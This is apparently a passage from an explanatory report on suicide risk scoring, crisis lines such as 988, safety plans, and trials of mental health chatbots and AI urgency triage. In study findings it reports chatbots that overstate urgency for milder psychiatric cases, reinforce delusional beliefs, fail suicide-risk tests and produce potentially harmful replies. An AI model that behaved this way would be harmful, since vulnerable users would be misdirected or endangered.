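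Even suicidal thoughts, the subject of most of the Columbia screener's questions, are a weak predictor of suicide. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* cites a meta-analysis of patients with mood disorders in which those with suicidal thoughts were not significantly more likely to die by suicide than those without. Many people have suicidal thoughts without acting on them, and some tell nobody before they act.

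Suicide risk ratings give some information about groups. In *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients*, patients rated high-risk had almost five times the odds of suicide of other patients, though results varied enormously between studies. But when very few patients die by suicide, most of the high-risk group survives even at five times the odds.

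The same reasoning applies to a statistic that critics of risk ratings often cite. According to NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, four in five people who die by suicide while in contact with UK mental health services had a rating of low or no risk at their last contact. This figure alone doesn't show whether the ratings are informative, because that also depends on how many patients receive a low rating. If a service rated 95% of its patients low-risk, and 80% of the suicides occurred among them, the other 5% would be nearly five times as likely to die by suicide as the low-risk patients. The ratings would be informative, but a service that helped only the high-risk group would miss most of the people who died.

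### The British advice against scoring

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines for England. Based on such results, NICE tells professionals in its September 2022 guideline on self-harm not to use scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. It also tells them not to sort people into low, medium and high risk for these purposes. It recommends that they instead ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

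NHS England has since extended this approach to all mental health practitioners in England, and calls the continued use of fixed risk categories "unacceptable". Its main reason is that suicidal impulses can change within minutes. Many people who act on them had no plan or intention shortly beforehand.

NICE's advice is a problem for supporters of a triage protocol. The Columbia screener's usual scoring sorts people into low, moderate or high risk and assigns a response to each level, which is close to what NICE tells clinicians not to do. NICE was writing for health professionals rather than software developers, but it would be odd for a chatbot to rely on a score more than a psychiatrist should.

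American health bodies disagree about screening patients for suicide risk. Spittal and colleagues note that the US Preventive Services Task Force doesn't advise primary care doctors to do it, while the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends asking everyone over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal thoughts. A developer that wanted one protocol for both countries would have to choose whose advice to follow.

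Seyedsalehi and Fazel's *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* criticises the British advice, arguing that NICE's evidence review included very little evidence and that the guideline drew stronger conclusions than it could support. A clinic with ten urgent appointments and thirty patients must also choose whom to see even if it doesn't score them, and a clinician's unaided judgement may be no fairer. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict*, a summary of its researchers' work, reports that most scales did no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings, which is a reason to doubt the ratings as well as the scales.

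A service has more need to predict risk when the help it offers is scarce. Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation in which a test that caught only 17% of cases, with 95% specificity, could still make follow-up contact cost-effective. They add that people below the threshold would miss out on help they could have used. An assistant can show everyone a helpline number or a safety plan at almost no cost, so it doesn't need to ration these by risk. Human reviewers and crisis counsellors have limited time, so it is hard to avoid deciding who they should help first.

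### Asking without predicting

Practitioners can reject risk scores and still ask about suicide. NHS England wants them to ask about suicidal thoughts, intentions and plans as part of a wider conversation. It suggests saying that many people have thoughts about ending their lives, then asking whether this person has. It also wants practitioners to find out what someone means by a remark such as "there's not much point any longer". An assistant faces a very similar problem when a user writes "I don't think I can keep doing this."

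The guidance warns against asking "Can you keep yourself safe?", because a closed question reveals little and puts the burden on the person. "What is on your mind at the moment about suicide?" invites a fuller answer. Practitioners shouldn't assume that a denial is true. An assistant could follow this advice without calculating a risk score.

An earlier British report, HQIP's *The assessment of clinical risk in mental health services* (2018), accepted that clinicians could use a scale as a prompt or to measure change, provided it was simple and part of a wider assessment. But it said a score should not determine treatment. On this view, the Columbia questions could help an assistant remember to ask about intention as well as thoughts, but the assistant should not add up the answers and conclude that someone with a low result needs less help.

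Clinicians still have to judge urgency. NHS England advises them to tell colleagues how worried they are and over what period, as in "I'm very concerned about their safety today," and to call the emergency services if necessary. This is effectively a triage disposition. It is based on what the person is saying and doing now, whereas risk scales are meant to forecast what they will do over the next six months or a year. Someone who writes that they have a plan and mean to carry it out tonight has reported an emergency, and an assistant can take them at their word without a prediction model. Most of the evidence against scales concerns forecasts, so it doesn't undermine a rule that such a statement calls for immediate help.

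### The arithmetic of rare events

Detecting a present danger is easier than forecasting a death, but it runs into the same difficulty when the danger is rare. Take again the hypothetical detector that catches 90% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity). If 0.15% of 1,000,000 weekly users are truly at risk, it finds 1,350 of those 1,500 people, misses 150 and wrongly flags 9,985 others. Its positive predictive value is therefore:

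1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

These inputs are illustrative. The prevalence comes from OpenAI's estimate of users whose chats contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is not a count of people at risk. The two accuracy figures are round numbers, not measurements of any company's detector. The result depends heavily on specificity, which the table varies while keeping the number detected at 1,350 of the 1,500.

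| Specificity | People wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99,850 | 1.3% |
| 95% | 49,925 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | 93% |

Sensitivity has much less effect on this figure. A detector that found all 1,500 people at 99% specificity would raise the positive predictive value only from 12% to 13%, although being found would matter a great deal to the extra 150 people.

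A detector that checks every message can wrongly flag the same person many times. Suppose it has 99.9% specificity per message and a user who is in no danger sends 50 messages a week. If errors were independent, that user would have almost a 5% chance of at least one false flag that week, so the detector would perform like the one in the 95% row. The true figure would probably be lower because real errors tend to cluster, for example in the chats of someone writing a crime novel. A developer that publishes a specificity should still state whether it applies to messages, conversations or people.

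A follow-up question can remove many of the false alarms. If the assistant asked all 11,335 flagged users directly about suicide, and 80% of those at risk said yes while 95% of the rest said no, about 1,080 people at risk and 499 others would remain flagged. That would raise the positive predictive value to 68%, but another 270 people at risk would be missed because they said no. An assistant could reasonably require a yes before alerting a family member, and still keep the helpline number on the screen for everyone who said no.

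Suicide is so rare that even a very accurate test would mostly flag people who will not die by it. About one person in 10,000 in the general population dies by suicide each year, and Spittal and colleagues calculate that an algorithm slightly better than most of those they reviewed would be correct for one in a thousand of the people it flagged. Carter and colleagues repeat an example by the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny, who imagined a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity on a hospital ward where 0.5% of patients die by suicide in a year. Even with that test, two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

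### What callers report

An assistant that refers people to a crisis line relies on that line to do what the assistant can't. Most of the evidence on whether these lines help comes from asking people who have used them. For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (2025), Gould, Lake and colleagues interviewed 437 suicidal adults who had called the American lifeline and summarised earlier studies of phone, chat and text services.

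| Service and year of study | What users reported |
|---|---|
| Phone, eight US centres (2007) | Less hopelessness, psychological pain and intent to die by the end of the call; 43% had suicidal thoughts again in the following weeks |
| Lifeline chat (2021) | Two-thirds of suicidal users found it helpful; nearly half felt less suicidal by the end |
| Veterans Crisis Line (2021) | Nearly 82% found it helpful; nearly 83% of suicidal callers said it helped stop them from killing themselves |
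| Crisis Text Line (2022) | Nearly 90% found it helpful; nearly half of suicidal texters felt less suicidal by the end |
| Phone, 12 US centres (2025) | Nearly 98% said the call helped; 88% said it stopped them from killing themselves |

In the few weeks that the 2007 study followed callers, their hopelessness and pain continued to ease, but their intention to die did not fall any further. Results for the call itself are similar in other countries. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reviews nine studies of phone lines, including services in Britain, Taiwan and Lebanon. All nine found less suicidal distress after the call, though they measured it in very different ways.

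People who already type to a chatbot may prefer texting a crisis line to calling one, but the results for text and chat lines are more modest than for phone lines. Although most users were glad of the conversation, about half of those who were suicidal did not feel less suicidal afterwards. Texters with severe depression or anxiety were also less likely to benefit.

The 88% figure for phone calls can't be a count of lives saved. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that only three or four in a hundred people at high risk would die by suicide in the next couple of years. Callers also can't know what they would have done if nobody had answered. Their answers do show that the call felt important to them, which matters because the service depends on people being willing to use it again.

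Gould's team also recruited callers in a way that favours good results. Counsellors asked for permission at the end of the call, so people who hung up early had no chance to take part, and they didn't ask anyone who needed the emergency services. Of the 1,169 callers they asked, 900 agreed. The researchers chose 642 at random and interviewed 437, on average about two weeks later. The interviews took place in 2020 and 2021, before the lifeline became 988 and its workload grew.

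The lack of a control group is a larger problem. People tend to call at their worst moment, and suicidal crises often pass, so many callers would have felt better an hour later anyway. Researchers can't ethically measure this by leaving a random group of suicidal callers unanswered. Before-and-after ratings can therefore show that people feel better by the end of a call, but not how much of the improvement the call caused.

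Callers may still be in danger after a call brings relief. A Chinese study, *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, followed 1,656 young people whom a hotline had assessed as high-risk. Within a year, 278 of them (16.8%) had carried out a suicidal act. The study lost contact with another 344, who were more likely to have reported a strong intention to die, so the true rate may be higher. Because there was no comparison group, the study can't show how many would have carried out a suicidal act if they had never called.

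Crisis Text Line also uses software to order its queue, moving people up if their first messages suggest serious danger. This is a milder use of prediction than the ones NICE rejects, because a texter ranked too low still gets a reply, but later. On a busy night, someone who opens with "hey, you there?" may wait behind people who were more explicit. The 2022 survey measured what texters thought of the conversation, so it can't show whether reordering the queue helped anyone.

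### Deaths after the launch of 988

The best evidence on deaths comes from a research letter by Patel, Liu and Jena, which *JAMA* published in April 2026. They used deaths among Americans aged 15 to 34 from 1999 to mid-2022 to project how many would die by suicide after the 988 lifeline began in July 2022. According to *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, there were 35,529 such deaths through the end of 2024, 11% fewer than the 39,901 projected.

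In the researchers' checks, deaths were 18.2% below the projection in the ten states where answered calls rose most. Newsday reports that the reduction was smaller among people over 65, who use the line less, and that England showed no similar change. England had no equivalent launch, but it is an imperfect comparison because the Samaritans were answering calls there throughout.

In the ten states with the lowest use, however, deaths were about 10.6% below the projection, according to GV Health News' *988 Hotline Leads to Fewer Suicides Among Young People, Study Finds*. If 988 explained the whole national fall, these states should have seen a much smaller one. Something else may have lowered deaths everywhere, or the projection may have been too high. The gap of about eight percentage points between the two groups of states is better evidence of the lifeline's effect than the headline figure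 of 11%. Even that gap could partly reflect other mental health services, if the states that promoted 988 most were also improving those.

Patel and colleagues don't claim that 988 was the only cause. Jill Harkavy-Friedman, who leads research at the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, called the results "very heartening" but wanted to see them replicated, according to PBS's *988 hotline linked to thousands of fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*. More recently, KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reports that suicides among people of all ages rose by nearly 250 in 2025, while contacts with 988 continued to grow. That total combines a record number of suicides involving firearms with a fall in other suicides.

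The congressional watchdog GAO found that the agency responsible for the lifeline mainly tracks how many contacts arrive, how many are answered and how quickly. Those figures are useful for staffing, but they don't show whether the lifeline helped callers.

### How many people use the number

Even an effective crisis line is a weak referral if few people contact it. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* describes a 2023 national survey in which less than 1% of American adults had used 988 for themselves, compared with 6% of those with serious psychological distress in the past month. Wise (2026) writes in *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* that fewer than one in five people in crisis use it. A person can be in serious distress without being in crisis, which may explain much of the difference.

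Neither figure measures what matters most for an assistant, which is how many people use a crisis line's number when given it during a crisis. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, none of the 53 people who had turned to AI in a crisis reported contacting a helpline afterwards. A group that small can't rule out a low rate of use. If 3% of such people called, a group of 53 would contain no callers about one time in five.

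Getting more of the flagged people to contact a crisis line may matter more than improving detection. The illustrative detector correctly flagged 1,350 people. If 6% of them contacted the line, 81 people would do so, compared with 270 if the rate were 20%. Finding the 150 people the detector missed would add only nine contacts at the 6% rate. A developer with limited time might therefore do more good by learning why people don't contact the line, and helping them overcome those obstacles, than by making the detector slightly more sensitive.

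If AI assistants became much better at persuading people to contact crisis centres, the centres would need more counsellors, or callers would wait longer. American centres received about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats between July 2022 and September 2025, or roughly half a million a month.

Referrals can also go out of date. 988 has lost its specialised service for LGBTQ+ young people, who had accounted for about a tenth of contacts (AJMC, 2026). An assistant that still promised these callers a specialist counsellor would be referring them to a service that no longer exists.

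### Safety plans and follow-up contact

Some kinds of help reduce self-harm without anyone having to predict it, so hospitals can offer them to every patient who comes in after harming themselves, regardless of their score on a risk scale. Spittal and colleagues list several that have worked for these patients, including cognitive behavioural therapy, brief follow-up contact and safety planning.

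The best-known safety plan, by the psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown, has six steps. In the first five, the person lists, in order, warning signs that a crisis is coming, ways of coping alone, people or places that offer distraction, friends or relatives who could help, and professionals and crisis lines. The last step is to make the surroundings safer. The order matters because it gives the person something to try at each stage. Many chatbots start by offering a crisis line number, which the plan doesn't include until the fifth step.

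Two-thirds of the callers Gould's team interviewed had made a plan with the counsellor for managing future suicidal thoughts, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026). Those with a plan were more likely to say the call had helped. The plan may have been the reason, but callers who were already getting on well with the counsellor would also have been more willing to make one.

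The hospital evidence may not apply to a plan that someone makes alone on a website. NHS England expects practitioners to write plans together with the person, review them, and share them with family where appropriate. A clinician can notice, for example, that a friend named in the plan has moved abroad. An assistant could ask about such things if the user wanted it to, but it would then be doing more than giving information.

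In a 2018 study that Gould and colleagues describe, 80% of suicidal callers who had received a follow-up call said it stopped them from killing themselves. Those with high risk scores or past attempts were more likely to say so, which suggests the people in most danger don't necessarily resent a second call. This study also relies on callers' own accounts.

Graupensperger (2025) studied something closer to what an AI company might build. When users of a mental health platform reported suicidal thoughts, staff tried to reach them within 24 hours. Suicidal thoughts recurred 30% less often among the people they reached, even after adjustment for how much treatment each person later had, and the improvement lasted for the six months of the study. But the people who answered the phone may have differed from those who didn't, for instance by being more hopeful or having more free time. Graupensperger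 also works for Spring Health, a company that sells mental health services. A trial that offered the call to a random half of users would show much more clearly whether it helps.

There is less evidence on warm handoffs for people who are suicidal. The favourable research that Saltz and Leibowicz cite concerned adolescents with depression and anxiety, and suicidal adults may respond differently. The idea is still plausible, because a handoff spares people from having to decide to ring a stranger, the step at which so many drop out. Unlike a banner, though, a handoff needs a person who is free to take over.

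### Police and hospital

Help that someone has not agreed to is harder to evaluate. When crisis line staff believe a caller is about to die, they may call the police or an ambulance, which practitioners call active rescue. This must sometimes save people, since someone who has just taken an overdose needs an ambulance more than a conversation about coping skills.

The evidence of harm is mostly testimony, such as the accounts that Saltz and Leibowicz heard. Their primer gives no rate of injury or trauma, and without one a developer can't weigh those harms against the lives saved. The surveys of callers don't supply that rate either. Gould's team excluded everyone who needed the emergency services, so its 98% approval rate doesn't include anyone whom police visited after the call.

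Fear of rescue does harm even when no rescue takes place. NHS England warns that fear of going to hospital often stops people from admitting they feel suicidal. Saltz and Leibowicz write that one bad experience with a hospital or the police can keep a person from seeking care the next time.

Admission to hospital doesn't end the risk of suicide either. Spittal and colleagues put the rate of suicide in the year after discharge from a psychiatric ward at 0.5%, about 50 times the rate in the general population. This shows that patients still need help when they leave, but not that admission harms them, because hospitals admit people who are already in great danger. About a third of the self-harm in the first year after discharge happens in the first four weeks, so a follow-up call may be most useful then.

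False alarms make compulsory help much harder to justify. If a company sent the police to everyone the illustrative detector flagged at 99% specificity, officers would visit more than seven people who were in no danger for every one who was in danger. Pokorny thought that even his hypothetical test, in which one alarm in three was correct, was too unreliable to justify hospitalizing patients against their will.

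Crisis lines have found that they can often avoid force. An earlier study by Gould and colleagues looked at callers whom counsellors believed to be at imminent risk. The more a caller engaged with the counsellor, the more likely the two were to reduce the danger together without involving the emergency services. Callers who engage may be easier to help in the first place, but the finding still supports keeping a frightened person talking while a trained human joins the conversation, and calling the police only if that fails or there is no time to try.

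## Whether mental health apps and chatbots help people

Trials of chatbots built to ease depression and anxiety suggest that people who use these chatbots feel somewhat better after a few weeks than people who don't. Little of this evidence applies directly to general-purpose assistants, because the people in the trials had signed up for help with their mood, many had fairly mild symptoms, and in some of the best-known trials staff watched for signs that participants were in danger.

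### The Therabot trial

Therabot, from Dartmouth College, is a generative chatbot, so it composes its own replies instead of choosing from a script. Its developers trained it on an original set of examples based on good practice in psychotherapy, particularly cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to use the chatbot, Therabot, or to join a waiting list. Therabot users received daily prompts for four weeks and could also start conversations themselves. The researchers measured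 symptoms again at eight weeks. Staff monitored the messages and stepped in when someone seemed to be at risk or the chatbot had replied badly.

Therabot users' depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51%, their anxiety symptoms by 31% and their concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These percentages compare users with their own earlier scores. Some users would probably have felt better anyway, so the percentages likely overstate the chatbot's effect. Still, Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot users did better than people on the waiting list on all three kinds of symptom.

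The eating disorder result is about prevention more than treatment. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* notes that participants in that group were at risk but did not have an established disorder. It also calls for larger trials that compare such chatbots with another treatment instead of a waiting list.

Nicholas Jacobson, who led the research, sees chatbots as a way to reach people who can't get a therapist. He estimates in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. But he and his colleagues warn that generative AI can become dangerous to people in a crisis if no clinician oversees it. If every conversation needed a clinician's attention, the shortage of providers would also limit how many people the chatbot could reach.

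### How large the benefits are

Trials measure symptoms with different questionnaires, so researchers convert the results to a common scale. An **effect size** is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary from person to person. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, found that depression scores improved by 2.67 points more with a therapy chatbot than with no treatment, on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The standard deviation was about 5.7, so the effect size was:

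2.67 ÷ 5.7 ≈ 0.47

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A nearly medium effect can still make little difference to a patient. Kuta and colleagues cite 3.3 points as the smallest clinically meaningful change on that questionnaire, and their chatbot's effect was smaller.

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, pooled 29 trials of CBT chatbots for adults with at least mild symptoms. At the end of the programme, the effect size was 0.55 for depression and 0.26 for anxiety. In the trials with a later follow-up, the effect was 0.32 for depression and no longer significant for anxiety. Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low, and as very low for the later anxiety results. Sixteen of the 29 trials used chatbots that follow fixed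 rules, which work very differently from ChatGPT or Claude.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, found an average effect of 0.30, barely statistically significant, across 14 trials of chatbots that generate at least some of their replies. They estimated that the true effect in a new setting could range from −0.85 to 1.67, where negative values mean worse outcomes. The range is so wide partly because the trials had little in common. One involved students who were nervous about speaking English, and another involved patients preparing for knee surgery.

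Zhang and colleagues rated five of the 14 trials as having a high risk of bias and had "some concerns" about the other nine, including the Therabot trial. They also found signs that trials with favourable results were more likely to be published.

Other reviews mostly agree that chatbots help more with depression than with anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* reports an effect of 0.40 for depression and close to zero for anxiety. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* describes an analysis of 18 trials that found effects of 0.26 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. The reviews probably include many of the same trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

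### Waiting lists, dropout and excluded patients

A chatbot's apparent benefit depends on what happens to the people who don't use it. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks with an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. The AI group ended with less anxiety than either of the others. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports average symptom scores (higher is worse) for 977 students in what appears to be the same trial, and names the platform as Kai.

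| Group | Anxiety before | Anxiety after | Depression before | Depression after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 7.64 | 6.72 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.15 | 7.88 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 7.91 | 8.90 |

Kai users' anxiety fell by less than a point, while anxiety in the other two groups rose by nearly 1.2 points. More than half of Kai's advantage came from the other students becoming more anxious. If Kai protected its users from a similar increase, that is a real benefit. But students on the waiting list knew they had not been given Kai, and disappointment may have affected how they felt or how they answered the questionnaires.

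The comparison with group therapy also gives only limited support for Kai. For anxiety, group therapy did no better than the waiting list, so the trial doesn't show that Kai would beat a therapy that works. For depression, the difference between Kai and group therapy was not significant by the researchers' own threshold.

Waiting lists don't explain all of the benefit found in other trials. When Gong and colleagues separated the trials by comparison group, the effect on depression was 0.49 against a waiting list or no treatment and 0.60 against something more active, such as usual care or another programme. For anxiety, the effects were 0.28 and 0.18 respectively. Neither difference was significant.

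Dropout can make a chatbot look better than it is. Suppose 100 people start using one, 60 finish and improve by five points, and 40 give up without improving. The average improvement is three points, but a researcher who counts only the finishers will report five. Sixteen of the trials that Gong and colleagues pooled counted only finishers. Intention-to-treat analysis, the more careful method, keeps everyone in their assigned group, but researchers have to estimate any missing scores. Shoshani and colleagues used this method for their main results, but only 64% of the students completed the check three months later.

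Trials also tend to exclude the people who matter most to the dispute over triage. Shoshani and colleagues excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders and those already in therapy. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, to reduce the risk of distress. Researchers can reasonably exclude people for safety, but the results then can't show how a suicidal or psychotic person would fare with the same chatbot.

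A mental health chatbot open to the public will have many users at risk of suicide. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* describes a generative chatbot whose users answered screening questions about suicide, with clinicians available to respond. The screening was positive for 13% of a general group of users and 20.5% of a group with clinical symptoms. Over the next 30 days, users' messages and further questionnaires raised the share of the second group with at least one alert to 26.5%. A single screening at sign-up would have missed these additional 39 people, out of 650 in the group.

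### Was it the therapy?

Kuta and colleagues ran one of the few trials that compared a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT. They assigned 44 adults to ChatMind, an app based on a short therapy focused on finding solutions. Another 60 used ChatGPT, mostly with the GPT-4o model, and 43 received no treatment. The researchers asked the ChatGPT users to talk to it about whatever was bothering them, as if it were an AI therapist, for at least ten minutes three times a week.

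After three weeks, depression scores had improved by 2.47 points more among ChatGPT users and 2.67 points more among ChatMind users than among people with no treatment. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure, and neither had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being.

If ChatMind's therapeutic method had caused most of the improvement, its users should have done noticeably better than ChatGPT's. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for either chatbot. Only 39% of ChatMind users completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of ChatGPT users, and more than a third of all participants never filled in the final survey. ChatGPT may also have used therapeutic techniques without special instructions, especially with people who treated it as a therapist.

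By contrast, *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025) reports a pilot trial with Afghan women that compared a waiting list with two versions of GPT-4, one instructed to listen with empathy, without judgement and with sensitivity to trauma. The researchers concluded that these instructions, rather than the model alone, played a critical part in the results. This supports a careful way of talking to people, which isn't the same as a course of therapy. The study was also very small, with 60 women across three groups.

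The largest trial of a general-purpose model found no lasting advantage in discussing personal problems with it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most received advice about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Those who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight afterwards. Two to three weeks later the groups no longer differed, and both felt roughly as they had before the conversation.

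Participants were members of the general public who each had a single conversation, so the trial can't show what weeks of support would do for someone who is depressed. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, it also can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. The trial still makes it harder to credit good advice for an improvement that small talk might have produced as well.

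Companionship and attention may account for some of the benefit in other trials. Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots designed mainly for social interaction and emotional support had a much larger effect than task-focused chatbots, which had almost none. They warn that this finding rests on few trials with very mixed results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that a well-being app called Flourish made students less lonely over six weeks, but its authors could not rule out that some of the effects came from general engagement or from students' sense of what the researchers hoped to find.

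An early trial suggests that conversation has some benefit beyond written advice. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, gave 34 students the CBT chatbot Woebot for two weeks and another 36 only information. The Woebot users became less depressed than the other group, but not less anxious. Everyone knew which group they were in, and the company behind Woebot took part in the research.

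Human contact doesn't seem to be the main thing that helps, at least for milder symptoms. Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference between chatbots people used alone and chatbots with human support, and the students in Shoshani's group therapy didn't become less anxious despite plenty of human contact. Having staff monitor a chatbot may matter more for the few users in danger than for the average symptom score.

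Regular, attentive conversation probably produces a fair share of the short-term benefit, and it is unclear how much a clinical method adds. This gives some support to the nonclinical view, because an assistant might help someone with a low mood just by listening well. These trials provide no evidence about triage, because they measured how people felt and not whether a chatbot sent them to the right care in time.

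### From therapy apps to general-purpose assistants

Someone who opens Therabot has decided to seek mental health help and expects questions about it. A person who mentions suicide to an assistant while editing a job application has not made that decision and may find the same questions intrusive. They also have not agreed to let staff read the conversation, as volunteers in a monitored trial can agree to do.

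A therapy app also has a narrower purpose, so its developer can write and test responses for a limited range of situations. A general-purpose assistant has to recognise distress in the middle of a short story, a tax question or an argument about football. Heinz and colleagues similarly point out that companion chatbots can be very engaging, but that their makers have not trained or evaluated them to treat clinical symptoms.

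Human oversight is probably the hardest feature to copy. When Kai's software flags a possible crisis, licensed clinicians review the case and can start a safety response. OpenAI's Trusted Contact also has reviewers, but they can only alert someone the user has named. In Kuta's trial, the ChatGPT group relied on the product's own safeguards. The researchers reported no safety incidents, but 60 people who weren't in psychiatric treatment are too few, and generally too well, to show much about how those safeguards work in an emergency.

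In Luettgau's trial, a second model checked each reply and replaced any it classified as harmful, a safeguard that ordinary ChatGPT users did not have. The researchers later judged that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful, and that without the filter 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. Telling GPT-4o to put safety first did not measurably change the rate of potentially harmful replies.

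Three-quarters of people who received personal advice from an assistant in Luettgau's trial later said they had followed it. Even when the advice had serious consequences or would be hard to reverse, more than 60% said they had followed it. These figures are self-reported, and few of the problems were emergencies. But if users respond the same way to advice about how soon to see a doctor, an assistant's judgment of urgency could do a great deal of good, or delay care for many people who trusted it if that judgment is poor.

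### Failures and harms

Chatbots have done poorly in tests of how they respond to suicide risk. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a 2025 test in which researchers sent 29 commercial chatbots messages that expressed increasing danger. None of the 29 met the criteria for an adequate response, though this result doesn't show which ones came close. Newer chatbots get at least some of this right, since all 17 that Nepal and colleagues tested in 2026 began by recommending outside help, but an adequate response may require more than that.

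Nobody knows how often such failures hurt people. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 papers. Of the 29 that studied chatbots as a source of mental health support, 18 used vignettes (short written cases) or similar tests, and only two examined conversations between patients and chatbots. A vignette can show that a chatbot is capable of a dangerous reply, but not how often users receive one or whether they believe it or act on it.

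Vignette tests may also underestimate the danger. Diel and colleagues note that researchers usually start each vignette in a new chat, so the tests miss the decline in long conversations that OpenAI has acknowledged. But the only survey among these papers suggested that regular users seldom encounter harmful content.

There is even less evidence on psychosis. Six of the seven papers on whether chatbots cause or worsen delusions were theoretical. The seventh tested chatbots with simulated users and found that the chatbots could reinforce delusional beliefs, especially when the user only hinted at them. Families have alleged in lawsuits that chatbots contributed to suicides, but individual allegations don't show how common such cases are, and courts haven't yet decided whether many of these claims are true.

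More research has examined dependence on chatbots, but it is hard to tell cause from effect. A study of 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but not the reverse. In a randomised trial of 981 people, the type of chatbot use researchers assigned made no significant difference to outcomes, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. Lonely or unhappy people may turn to chatbots more often, so a developer can't conclude that its product is harmful just because its heaviest users are unwell.

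Diel and colleagues deliberately left out research on benefits, so their review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. They also included papers that had not been peer-reviewed, and they did not grade the quality of individual studies.

The trials with favourable results can't settle the question either, because they are too small to detect rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial that gave it to 200 people would have about an 82% chance of including no cases. Researchers also can't ethically expose people to a chatbot to find out whether it harms them. Diel and colleagues suggest examining the chat histories of people who became delusional, which could at least show whether the chatbot's replies encouraged the belief or the person held it before the first message.

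## How accurately general-purpose assistants judge urgency

Luettgau's trial suggests that many people act on a chatbot's advice, so a wrong answer about urgency could send someone to hospital unnecessarily or keep them at home in an emergency. Two research teams tested how well chatbots judge urgency in 2026 and got almost opposite results. In one test, chatbots recognised most psychiatric emergencies but often overstated the urgency of milder cases. In the other, ChatGPT Health missed half of the medical emergencies.

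### Fifteen chatbots and 112 psychiatric cases

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 28 combinations of a psychiatric problem and a danger, such as depression with self-neglect or psychosis with a risk of violence. For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote four vignettes, one at each level of urgency, and a psychiatrist checked all 112. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned the vignettes into messages from the patient or a worried relative. Each message was meant to contain every fact needed to judge the case, and the chatbot had to choose one of the four levels without asking questions.

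The researchers tested chatbots from eight developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4, as well as older models such as GPT-4o. They ran the tests through a developer interface, mostly in March 2026, so the results don't reflect any safeguards that exist only in the consumer apps.

| Level | Care the case needed | Correct answers | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Self-care or an appointment already booked | 46.2% | 53.8% |
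| Intermediate | Assessment within a week | 19.6% | 80.4% |
| Urgent | Assessment within 24 to 48 hours | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Emergency | Assessment now | 94.4% | Not possible |

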